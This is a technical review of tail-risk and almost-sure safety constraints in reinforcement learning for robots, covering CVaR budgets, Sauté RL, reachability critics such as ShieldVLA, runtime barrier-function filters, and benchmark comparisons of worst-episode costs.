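A plan can meet a CVaR limit at the start of an episode but exceed the same limit partway through, which researchers call time inconsistency. For example, a robot might enter a crowded workshop in 10% of its episodes and injure someone in 10% of those visits, at a cost of 1,000 per injury. Injuries then occur in 1% of all episodes, so the CVaR for the worst 10% is 100, which exactly meets a budget of 100. Once the robot is in the workshop, the chance of injury is 10%, so the CVaR from there is 1,000, ten times the budget.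 If the robot applied the same limit again at that point, it would have to reject its own plan.

The best action can also depend on what has already happened. If $\nu$ is 5 and each bump costs 1, the first five bumps in an episode add nothing to the excess $(C-\nu)^+$. Every later bump adds 1, which the constraint multiplies by $1/\alpha$. Two robots in the same place with the same view of the room may therefore have reason to act differently if only one has already bumped into five things.

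Chow and colleagues handle this by adding the remaining allowance to the state. The allowance starts at $\nu$ and falls with each cost. If it is below zero at the end of the episode, there is a penalty. For fixed $\nu$ and $\lambda$, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, so a critic can use the usual recursion. They cite Bäuerle and Ott, who show that an optimal policy needs only the time, the current state and the accumulated cost, rather than the full history. Tamar and colleagues left out this extra information in Tetris and still got sensible behaviour, though such a policy may not be optimal.

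With discounted costs, the remaining allowance must be divided by $\gamma$ at each step. VIA does this too, but it sets the starting allowance from undiscounted episode costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an unused allowance of 5 grows to almost 14 after 100 steps, so the critic's threshold no longer matches the one in the constraint. This matters little for policy B at $\alpha = 0.1$, because the allowance starts at zero and every cost counts in full, as under an average budget.

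Nested risk measures restore the recursion by applying CVaR at each step to the CVaR already calculated for the next states, which changes what the constraint limits. In the workshop example, the nested value is 1,000 at the door, and because the robot enters the workshop in 10% of episodes, it is also 1,000 at the start. The robot now judges the plan the same way at both points, so nested CVaR is consistent over time. However, the constraint can be far stricter than $\alpha$ suggests. Here it applies to the worst 10% of the worst 10%, or 1% of episodes, and with ten such stages it could depend on one episode in ten billion.

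Lee and colleagues change the constraint differently. They work with optimized certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR and has the same form as Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula: choose a threshold, then add the average of some function of the excess over it. They apply the measure to individual steps instead of the episode total. For CVaR, each step cost $c$ becomes

$$\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}(c-\nu)^+$$

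When the threshold $\nu$ is fixed, this is an ordinary step cost, so a standard algorithm such as PPO can train on it while an outer loop adjusts $\nu$ and the multipliers. Lee and colleagues prove that their Lagrangian version has the same optimal value as the constrained problem if some policy meets every constraint by some margin for each threshold in a range around the optimal one. With a neural network policy, the two values can differ slightly.

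A per-step constraint is convenient, but it limits the worst steps rather than the worst episodes. Suppose one robot has 50 harmful steps in one episode out of 100, and another has a single harmful step in every second episode. If each harmful step has a cost of 1 and episodes are equally long, the undiscounted step costs have the same distribution, so both robots satisfy a per-step constraint or neither does. Their episode CVaRs at $\alpha = 0.01$ are 50 and 1. However, a per-step constraint with a small enough $\alpha$ can distinguish one violent blow from 50 light touches with the same total cost, which episode CVaR cannot do.

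### Predicted tails and finished episodes

A critic's CVaR differs from the CVaR of finished episodes even if the critic is perfectly accurate. The critic usually predicts discounted cost from a given state and action onwards, so it gives less weight to late harm and leaves out costs already incurred. Averaging the critic's CVaR over states also doesn't give the CVaR of all episodes. Suppose half of a robot's episodes start in a cluttered room and always cost 10, while the other half start in an empty room and cost nothing. The CVaR for each room is its fixed cost, so the average of the two is 5, but the CVaR of all episodes at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 10.

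In their implementation of WCSAC, Tetteh and Fleming fix the multiplier at 5, train against the critic's estimate, and use finished episodes only for evaluation. If the critic underestimates the tail, training can therefore go wrong without the fixed multiplier correcting for the error.

Keswani and colleagues use both quantities. The critic's estimates steer the policy away from risky actions, while the CVaR of recently finished episodes determines the multiplier $\lambda$. Violations that have already occurred therefore affect $\lambda$ even if the critic failed to predict them. Rare injuries still make $\lambda$ erratic, as they do under an average budget. If the CVaR were calculated from the last 100 episodes, one injury would raise it from 0 to 100 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

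VIA also adjusts $\lambda$ from finished episodes because its critic learns partly from the behaviour of older policies. But its published rule compares the budget with the VaR plus the average episode cost, rather than with the CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.1$, policy A, which only bumps furniture, has a VaR of 2 and an average cost of 2, for a total of 4. Policy B, which injures people, has a VaR of 0 and an average cost of 2, for a total of 2. With a budget of 2.3, the rule would raise $\lambda$ for policy A and lower it for policy B, although policy A's CVaR is 2 and policy B's is 20.

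## What do worst-case and almost-sure constraints promise?

A policy can occasionally injure people and still meet a CVaR budget if the average cost over the tail is low enough. Engineers use almost-sure and worst-case constraints when they want to allow no violations at all. Researchers use these names for at least four different guarantees, and a policy can satisfy one while violating the others.

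| Promise | Condition | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure safety | $P(C \le d) = 1$ | Events to which the model of the environment gives zero probability |
| Safety under bounded disturbances | $C_w \le d$ for every disturbance $w$ in a set $W$ | Any disturbance outside $W$ |
| Safety under every plausible model | $\max_{P \in U} \mathbb{E}_P[C] \le d$ | Harm that is rare under every model $P$ in the set $U$ |
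| A safe worst moment | $\min_t \ell(s_t) \ge 0$, where $\ell$ is a safety margin | Violations on other trajectories |

A robust Markov decision process replaces a single set of transition probabilities with many plausible ones and aims for safety under all of them. This protects against simulator errors, such as a slightly wrong value for floor friction. But within each model, the constraint usually still limits average cost. Policy B, which injures a person in one episode in 500 at a cost of 1,000, has an average cost of 2. If the set includes models in which injuries are up to 10% more common, the worst average is 2.2, and policy B still meets a budget of 2.3. It fails only if the set includes models in which injuries are over 15% more common.

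Judging a trajectory by its worst moment means using its lowest safety margin instead of its total cost. This doesn't determine which trajectories count, and an algorithm can still average those margins over many outcomes.

Almost-sure safety separates the two example policies. With a budget of 2.3, policy A passes because its two bumps cost exactly 2 in every episode. Policy B fails, and would fail even if it injured someone in only one episode in a billion. But if an injury costs 1, as every violation does in SafeVLA, policy B passes because its cost never exceeds 1. So the designer has to give injuries a high enough cost or, more simply, a separate budget of zero.

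### When the only safe policy stands still

Suppose a robot's distance sensor has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The sensor could report a metre of clearance when a person is touching the robot, but only with an error of 100 standard deviations. The probability of that is tiny but not zero, so an almost-sure constraint forbids every movement whose safety depends on the reading. Likewise, if the model assigns any probability to a bystander lunging into the robot's path, the robot can't move near bystanders. Standing still may then be the only policy that satisfies the constraint, and if somebody could trip over the stationary robot, no policy satisfies it.

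Designers can make a worst-case constraint achievable by assuming limits, for example that the sensor is never wrong by more than 5 cm and nobody moves faster than 2 m/s. A robot that needs half a second to stop must then stay farther from people than the metre they can cover in that time, plus its own stopping distance and the sensor error. The guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs at 4 m/s. If one episode in a million includes such a child, the designer has accepted a small risk by choosing these limits, much as they would by choosing $\delta$ for a chance constraint.

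A robot can also reach a state with no safe action. In their 2023 paper on safe exploration, Wachi and colleagues give the example of a cost limit of 0.1 per step when every available action has a cost of 0.5. They assume an emergency stop that can return the system to its starting state from anywhere, but a robot halfway down a staircase with a pan of hot oil has no equivalent. Their algorithm, MASE, estimates each action's cost with an error bar, considers only actions whose upper estimate is within the limit, and triggers the emergency stop if there are none. It violated no constraints in their simulated tests, even during training. But the error bars are correct only with probability $1-\delta$, so MASE guarantees the almost-sure constraint only with high probability.

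### Carrying the unspent budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, train for almost-sure safety without a Lagrange multiplier. As Chow and colleagues do with the CVaR allowance, they add the unspent budget $z$ to the state. After a step with cost $c_t$, the update is

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget stays overspent. The policy earns its normal reward while the remaining budget $z$ is at least zero, and minus infinity once it falls below zero. Any chance of overspending then makes the average reward minus infinity, so the best policy never overspends, provided such a policy exists.

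With a budget of 2.3 and no discount, $z$ falls to 1.3 after one bump and 0.3 after two, and a third would take it to −0.7. Policy A finishes every episode at 0.3. Policy B stays at 2.3 until it injures someone, and in that step $z$ drops to −997.7. Sootla and colleagues describe $z$ as a risk indicator from which a policy can learn to act cautiously. That makes sense for harms that accumulate, such as bumps, but $z$ gives no warning of a single severe accident.

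When costs are discounted, the unspent budget grows, as the CVaR allowance does. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 2.3 exceeds 1,000 after 605 harmless steps, so the robot could then injure someone and remain within the budget. The constraint would still hold with probability 1 because it limits the discounted cost.

Training can't use an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues apply a finite penalty $n$ at every step after the budget runs out. They prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows, but for any fixed $n$ the policy again trades harm against reward. Suppose a shortcut earns one extra unit of reward per episode and injures someone in one episode in a million. If the reward discount is 0.99, the penalties after an injury add up to at most $100n$, or $n/10{,}000$ when averaged over all episodes. The shortcut is still worth taking if $n$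 is below 10,000.

The proof also covers environments with normally distributed disturbances, in which the robot has some probability of entering every region of states. If one of those regions means an injury, no policy can satisfy the constraint. The finite-penalty version still produces a policy, so an engineer might not notice that the constraint was impossible to satisfy.

The method is practical because it changes the environment without changing the learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues combine it with five existing algorithms, and they can train one policy for a range of budgets by varying the starting budget during training. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists the method's safety guarantee as applying only after training has converged.

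### Seeing an unavoidable violation in advance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, can identify danger before any cost arises. It starts with a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative when state $s$ violates the constraint. For a robot near a person, this could be the distance between them minus a required clearance. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

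$V(s)$ is the lowest margin on the path ahead from state $s$, under the policy that keeps that minimum as high as possible. The robot can stay safe from $s$ onward if $V(s)$ is at least zero, but a violation is unavoidable if it is negative.

Suppose a robot is heading straight for a person 1 m away and can't steer aside. The required clearance is 0.3 m, so its current margin is 0.7 m and it still meets the requirement. But it needs 0.9 m to stop, so even if it brakes at once, it will end up 0.1 m from the person. That is 0.2 m less than the required clearance, so its value is −0.2 m.

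*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers bounded disturbances, by describing a game between the robot and an adversary that picks them. The adversary tries to lower the minimum margin and may respond to the robot's actions, but can't anticipate future ones. If the game's value is at least zero, the robot can stay safe against every disturbance within the bounds. Some papers, including *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), measure the violation instead of the margin, so their minima and maxima are swapped.

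Numerical methods can compute $V$ for small systems, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem that *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) calls the curse of dimensionality. A seven-joint arm described by the angle and speed of each joint has 14 variables, so a grid with 100 values per variable has $10^{28}$ cells.

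A critic can learn an approximation instead. Rather than adding current and future costs, a reachability critic takes the lower of the current margin and the best predicted future minimum:

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In the braking example, the lower of 0.7 and −0.2 is −0.2, and this value passes back unchanged to every earlier state from which the violation was unavoidable.

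Repeating this update doesn't reliably bring a learned estimate closer to the right answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues with a discounted version that does:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the original value. When $\gamma$ is below 1, discounting can make a state look safe even though a violation is unavoidable. Suppose the margin stays at 0.7 until an unavoidable violation with a value of −0.2. The discounted value $k$ steps earlier is $0.7 - 0.9\gamma^k$, which is positive 26 or more steps before the violation at $\gamma = 0.99$, and five or more steps before it at $\gamma = 0.95$. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* proposes a different update, partly because some earlier discounted versions changed the meaning of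 reachability to get convergence.

The critic also has to learn from data. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), good estimates need many samples, and networks may forget what they learned earlier, so safety is hard to guarantee with limited training.

### A reachability critic for VLA policies

Tayal and Nambi train VLA policies with a reachability critic in ShieldVLA. The critic estimates the value $Q$ of taking action $a$ after observation $o$:

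$$Q(o,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(o) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(o),\ \mathbb{E}_{o'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(o',a')\big]\Big\}$$

The formula takes the minimum over time but averages over the next observation $o'$. Suppose the margin is 0.7 now, and an action leads to a value of 0.7 in 998 cases out of 1,000 and to a violation with a value of −1 in the other two. The average is still almost 0.7, so the critic rates the action as safe. The estimate would turn negative only if the chance of a violation exceeded about 40%. A worst-case update would use −1 instead of the average. Even a perfectly trained ShieldVLA critic could therefore rate a risk like policy B's as safe.

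$Q$ is the gate that switches training between the task reward and the safety signal: the reward applies only while $Q$ for the policy's preferred action is above a threshold. The safety signal pushes the policy towards actions with a higher $Q$, and a weight $\beta$ sets its strength:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the mean episode cost in the latest batch and $\eta$ is a step size. This is the usual multiplier update for an average-cost budget, and for household navigation the budget is 2.32, practically the same as SafeVLA's. Tayal and Nambi keep $\beta$ between 0.5 and 15, so, unlike an ordinary multiplier, it can't fall to zero when the average is under budget.

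To compute the margins, a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rates the dangers in each camera frame, and its weighted ratings are added up to give a severity score. In the household tasks, dangerous equipment and precarious objects have a weight of 5, fragile objects 4, corners 3 and blind spots 2. A logistic regression then converts severity into a margin. It is trained only on labels for whether anything unsafe happened during an episode, and every frame gets its episode's label.

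The scores are only slightly better than chance. Tayal and Nambi measure how often an unsafe frame receives a worse score than a safe one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 55% for household navigation. In a simpler navigation task, it was 61% for frames shortly before contact, after another model had suggested extra scoring criteria. The household figure probably understates the scorer's accuracy, because harmless frames from an unsafe episode count as unsafe.

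### ShieldVLA's results

Tayal and Nambi compare ShieldVLA with SafeVLA's method in five simulated environments, with 200 test episodes in each. They count an episode as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without any violations, which is much stricter than the measure in the SafeVLA paper.

| Environment | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Mean cost, SafeVLA | Mean cost, ShieldVLA |
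|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL (simple car among obstacles) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav (small wheeled robot) | 0.34 | 0.54 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 0.34 | 0.49 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach (arm beside a cylinder) | 0.34 | 0.45 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

The average gain in success is 0.13, as the paper reports. The paper also reports a 57% reduction in cost, but the five reductions in the table average about 47%. The average would be 57% if ShieldVLA's cost in Dubins-VL were zero, as the paper's text says, instead of the 1.30 in its tables.

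In household navigation, VisionCBF, an earlier method that learns a safety boundary from images, had a lower average cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 against 1.44), but it succeeded in only 24% of episodes.

These figures do not describe the worst episodes directly. However, successful episodes have zero cost by definition, so all the cost comes from the others. In household navigation, the average cost of those other episodes is $1.44/0.32 = 4.5$ under ShieldVLA and $1.82/0.41 = 4.4$ under SafeVLA. The improvement there came from more successes, since the remaining episodes were no milder. In Franka-Reach, the same calculation gives 6.4 against 20.3, so the remaining episodes also had much lower costs.

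Tayal and Nambi ran ablations that changed one component at a time. In TurtleBot-Nav, they replaced the gate with a penalty based on the same critic. Success fell from 0.54 to 0.33, but the cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8, still far below SafeVLA's 14.6. They attribute the gains to the gate, which seems right for success, but most of the reduction in cost appears to come from the critic and its margins.

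In another test, they replaced the vision-language model's scores with a plain collision signal:

| Environment | Success, image scores | Success, collision signal | Mean cost, image scores | Mean cost, collision signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.54 | 0.31 | 6.90 | 2.80 |
| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 0.49 | 0.60 | 5.50 | 7.14 |
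| Franka-Reach | 0.45 | 0.25 | 3.50 | 1.20 |

Tayal and Nambi say that the collision signal made task performance collapse in three of the four environments, but the table shows a large drop in only two. In those two, the collision signal also cut the cost by around 60%, so an engineer worried about severe harm might well prefer it there.

The gate's threshold also matters a great deal. In theory, a value of zero separates safe states from those where failure is unavoidable. In Dubins-VL, a threshold of zero gave a mean cost of 4.24, worse than SafeVLA's 2.66. Raising the threshold to 0.05 cut the mean cost to 0.82, and raising it to 0.15 cut it to 0.08. The learned boundary was evidently in the wrong place, and a hand-tuned margin corrected for the error.

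ShieldVLA also handled unfamiliar colours and lighting better than SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi's explanation is that the critic becomes more cautious under visual uncertainty, so the gate steers the policy towards recovery. However, the gate operates only during training and the robot runs the policy alone, so the gate can't have steered it in the tests. The policy may have learned to act more cautiously during training, but the experiments don't test this.

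Tayal and Nambi describe all their safety claims as empirical. They prove that the critic's update converges when the critic can store a separate value for every state and action, but the proof doesn't extend to a neural network with limited data and imperfect margins. They also acknowledge that the critic can learn the safe boundary only in regions the robot visits, so when accidents are very rare, the threshold has to be tuned by hand. All five of their environments are simulations. Both feasibility gating and carrying the budget in the state failed in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, which have many hazards.

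### Checks outside the policy

AEGIS, the system in *VLSA*, leaves the trained policy unchanged and corrects its actions while the robot runs. A vision-language model picks out the obstacle most likely to be in the way. An object detector and depth cameras locate it, and the software fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper. If $h$ is the distance between them, the corrected action is the one closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

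$$\dot{h} \ge -10h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the distance changes. This is a control barrier function, which limits the speed of approach. At a distance of 10 cm, the gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 1 cm the limit is 10 cm/s, and at zero the gripper can't come any closer. Since the rule comes from geometry, the robot doesn't need to have caused any collisions to learn it. For a harm that almost never happens in training, that is a considerable advantage.

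*VLSA* proves that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if it starts clear of it, the system has identified the right obstacle, and the ellipsoids representing the gripper and obstacle fully enclose them. When the policy controlled both the gripper's position and rotation, AEGIS avoided collisions in 68.9% of 1,600 simulated episodes, compared with 17.1% for the unmodified policy, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. When the policy controlled only the gripper's position, 77.9% of episodes had no collisions.

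That is a large improvement, but nearly a third of the episodes with full control still included a collision. *VLSA* attributes these mainly to perception: the system chose the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or underestimated its size. To remove stray measurements, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which may cut off part of the obstacle and break the proof's assumption that the ellipsoid encloses it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the rest of the arm or any second obstacle, and *VLSA* leaves fast-moving obstacles to future work. Corrected actions may also take the arm on a detour into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, where the policy may behave erratically.

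Engineers can also analyse a policy after training and before use. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* does this for VIA, its CVaR-trained policy. For each state on a recorded path, the program POLAR calculates bounds on every action the network could choose if each input were wrong by up to 0.01. The check then simulates nine actions from within these bounds for one control interval each, and passes the state if the robot stays more than 0.4 m from obstacles in all nine simulations.

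POLAR's bounds on the actions are mathematically guaranteed to hold if observation error stays within that limit. POLAR does not guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions, as the paper acknowledges, because the check tries only nine actions and looks only one interval ahead. The check also covers only the states the robot visited.

The physical tests show that a safety rate per state does not measure the probability of harm per episode. Over 500 trials, 99.2% of states passed, slightly more than in simulation, but the robot collided in 8% of trials, compared with 1.7% in simulation. Even in the trials that ended in a collision, 91% of states passed. The verification times imply about 91 states per path, so a policy could have one failing state on every path and 98.9% of its states would still pass.

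POLAR also needs a small network, because its approximation errors accumulate as the network grows. VIA's policy has 26 inputs and hidden layers 26 units wide, and verification takes 2.5 seconds per state. The SafeVLA policy takes in two camera images with about half a million colour values in total, and the networks in larger VLA policies have billions of parameters. Even if POLAR could handle these policies, a small error in every pixel would poorly represent a person stepping into view.

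## Do tail-aware constraints make the worst episodes safer in experiments?

Papers on tail-aware training often don't report how bad the worst episodes were. Keswani and colleagues, for example, train against CVaR but give only mean costs in their main results. Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail by running each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest costs, which gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the cost budget of 25.

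### Average-cost budgets in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming ran their first tests on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal1, a small robot drives to a target among hazards, and PointGoal2 is a harder version. In PointButton1, the robot has to press the right button while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. The researchers trained policies with five standard methods designed to keep average cost within a budget.

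| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
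| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

In the nine results, the worst 10% of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine also exceeded the budget on average, usually by a factor of two or more, which weakens them as evidence against average-cost budgets. In those eight, the training methods failed to enforce the constraint, so the results don't show how costly the worst episodes would be if it were met.

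CPO on PointGoal1 is the clear case of a policy that is safe on average but unsafe in the tail. Its mean cost of 19 is within budget, but the worst 10% of its episodes average 139 and account for 73% of the total cost. The other 90% average less than 6. CPO's return was also only about a ninth of the best methods' return, so the robot accomplished little.

### Stricter constraints in the same tasks

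Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs with one random seed each:

- feasibility gating, in which a reachability critic decides whether training pursues reward or safety (13 runs);
- the unspent budget as part of the state, as in Sauté RL (4 runs);
- a multiplier that responds to the tail of recent episode costs (12 runs);
- a quantile critic that penalises each action by its predicted tail cost, along with a tail-driven multiplier (9 runs).

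None of the methods worked. As each method penalised cost more heavily, return fell towards zero, while the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where Tetteh and Fleming tried only the last two families of methods, this mean stayed between 200 and 420.

They suggest that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty on danger also discourages the task. That could explain the lost return, but not the high costs. A robot that starts clear of the hazards and doesn't move has a cost of zero, so a policy with no return and a tail cost of 130 is worse than doing nothing. Training seems to have failed to find safe policies that existed.

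Some details of the experiment may have contributed to the result. The tail-driven multiplier used the ten most recent episodes, so when it tracked $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ it depended only on the worst one. Tetteh and Fleming also ran the standard 100-episode test on only 16 of the constrained policies, and have only training records for the rest.

### Running under a speed limit

The results were much better in the four running tasks with a speed limit. For these, Tetteh and Fleming used OQ-SAC, their adaptation of ORAC. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ORAC. OQ-SAC has a quantile critic and penalises the predicted average of the worst quarter of future costs. While collecting data, it also shifts each action towards ones that might earn more reward or have a lower tail cost than the critics currently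 estimate.

The table gives the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes, averaged over training runs. WCSAC is the version with a Gaussian critic.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 597 | 581 | 0 |
| Ant | 0.9 | 6.1 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Hopper | 1.0 | 97 | 18 | 180 |
| Walker2d | 10.7 | 6.8 | 54 | 34 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and on four of five seeds in Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d seed had a tail of 28.3. OQ-SAC kept a useful return in all four tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe run in every task, including the two where its average was below 25.

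The tail penalty may not be what made the policies tail-safe. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on mean cost, the policies were still tail-safe on every seed in both tasks they tried. In Hopper, this variant had a tail cost of 0.5 and a return of 1,246, compared with a return of 877 for the full method. In single runs, ordinary Lagrangian methods also produced tail-safe policies when trained with an average-cost budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25. SAC-Lagrangian did so in both HalfCheetah and Hopper, and PPO-Lagrangian only in Hopper.

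Tail-aware training was not enough to produce a safe tail in the navigation experiments, and in the running experiments a safe tail was possible without it. WCSAC's results in Hopper and Walker2d suggest that tail-aware training isn't always enough in running either, although Tetteh and Fleming gave WCSAC a cost weight of 5, compared with 20 to 30 for OQ-SAC.

Those weights may matter more than the choice between mean and tail. Tetteh and Fleming fix OQ-SAC's weight for each task beforehand and don't use the budget in training, so OQ-SAC doesn't enforce a constraint in the usual sense. SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts its weight to meet the budget, ended with a mean cost of 308 in HalfCheetah, 12 times the budget. OQ-SAC and its mean-cost variant may have succeeded mainly because their penalty weights were large and fixed.

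### Safe episodes that are also productive

Tetteh and Fleming propose that a policy's tail can be controlled when the policy often produces episodes that are both safe and high-return. An OQ-SAC policy for HalfCheetah stayed within budget in all 200 episodes, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

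The pattern makes sense for these tasks, since a runner can avoid the cost by slowing down slightly, whereas a robot in a crowded room has to find a way around each hazard. But the explanation is partly circular. If ten or more episodes in a hundred cost over 25, the mean of the worst ten must be over 25. Every tail-safe policy must therefore have more than 90% safe episodes in its test, and if its return is high, most of them will usually be productive. The condition would be more useful if engineers could check it early in training to predict which tasks will cause trouble.

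Tetteh and Fleming call it an association, neither necessary nor sufficient. Their own test on PointGoal1, in which they changed only the number of hazards, includes a counterexample:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Mean return of those episodes | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82 |
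| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397 |

With one hazard, 90% of episodes were safe and their return was high, yet the tail's average cost was still over budget. With two hazards, 94% were safe, so the policy would meet a chance constraint that allows 10% of episodes to exceed a cost of 25. But its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177 for the tail's average to reach 116. Each row comes from one training run, so the odd result for two hazards may be due to chance.

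The main comparisons also have small samples, mostly three training runs per method. The tail was controllable in all of the running tasks and none of the navigation tasks, so the experiments can't separate the effect of frequent safe episodes from other differences between running and navigation. The policies received a short list of numbers instead of camera images, and each task had only one cost signal.

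Two larger gaps remain for rare severe harm. First, a 10% tail is far from rare. Policy B injures a person in one episode in 500, so a test of 100 episodes would usually include no injuries. Tangri and Calliess find that CVaR estimates break down when violations are this scarce. Second, the costs count violations regardless of severity. In Tetteh and Fleming's plots, the worst navigation episodes accumulate cost over a large part of the run, so they involve prolonged minor trouble rather than a single grave accident.

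### ORAC's lower tails

McCarthy and colleagues got much better results in navigation. They used modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400 steps per episode and a budget of 10, the same allowance per step as a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps. They trained ten policies per method for five million steps, or about 12,500 full episodes, compared with about 1,000 episodes in Tetteh and Fleming's runs.

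The number after each tail-aware method in the table is the tail size used in training.

| Method | PointGoal1: return | Mean cost | Mean of worst 25% | PointButton1: return | Mean cost | Mean of worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC, 0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 16.5 |
| ORAC, 0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 13.2 |
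| WCSAC, 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

Both tail-aware methods, ORAC and WCSAC, cut the average cost of the worst episodes by more than half. They lost less than a tenth of the return on PointGoal1, but up to 31% on PointButton1 when the tail was the worst quarter of episodes. With that tail, only ORAC met the cost limit of 10 on PointGoal1, and neither method met it on PointButton1. With the worst half as the tail, both methods met the limit on PointGoal1, but only ORAC met it on PointButton1, where the worst half averaged 9.6 for ORAC and 11.9 for WCSAC. Most of the differences between ORAC and WCSAC are smaller than the variation between training runs.

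Since costs can't be negative, the worst 10% of episodes can average at most 2.5 times as much as the worst 25%. ORAC's worst 10% on PointGoal1 therefore averaged at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments with stricter constraints, the average for the worst 10% stayed above about five times the budget even when the robot earned nothing. Keswani and colleagues report a mean cost of 3.2 for WCSAC on PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, so its worst 10% averaged at most 32, though its return was low. The failure in Tetteh and Fleming's tests was therefore probably avoidable on this task. Longer training and the modified simulation could both explain the difference.

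The way a method calculates CVaR also affects how bad the worst episodes are. McCarthy and colleagues trained WCSAC on the worst half of outcomes using two calculations, with five training runs for each. On PointButton1, the worst half of episodes had a mean cost of 25.8 when the critic averaged sampled quantiles and 13.0 with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Both were over the budget of 10.

### More than a tighter average?

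SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its average budget on both tasks, so McCarthy and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how bad the worst episodes would be if an average budget were met. The tail-aware methods also reduced the mean cost by at least as large a proportion as the tail cost. On PointGoal1, the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes was 2.0 times the overall mean under SAC-Lagrangian and 2.4 to 2.7 times the mean under the other methods. In a simulation of building energy use, where cost measures uncomfortable temperatures, the average for the worst 5% of episodes was about 1.1 times the mean under all three methods. An ordinary average budget of 4 on PointGoal1 might have produced a tail similar to that of the tail-aware methods, but the comparison didn't include one.

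Keswani and colleagues reached a similar result when they varied the tail size in their own method. Smaller tails lowered the average cost with little change in returns, while a tail of 100%, which is the plain average, often left the cost near or above the limit.

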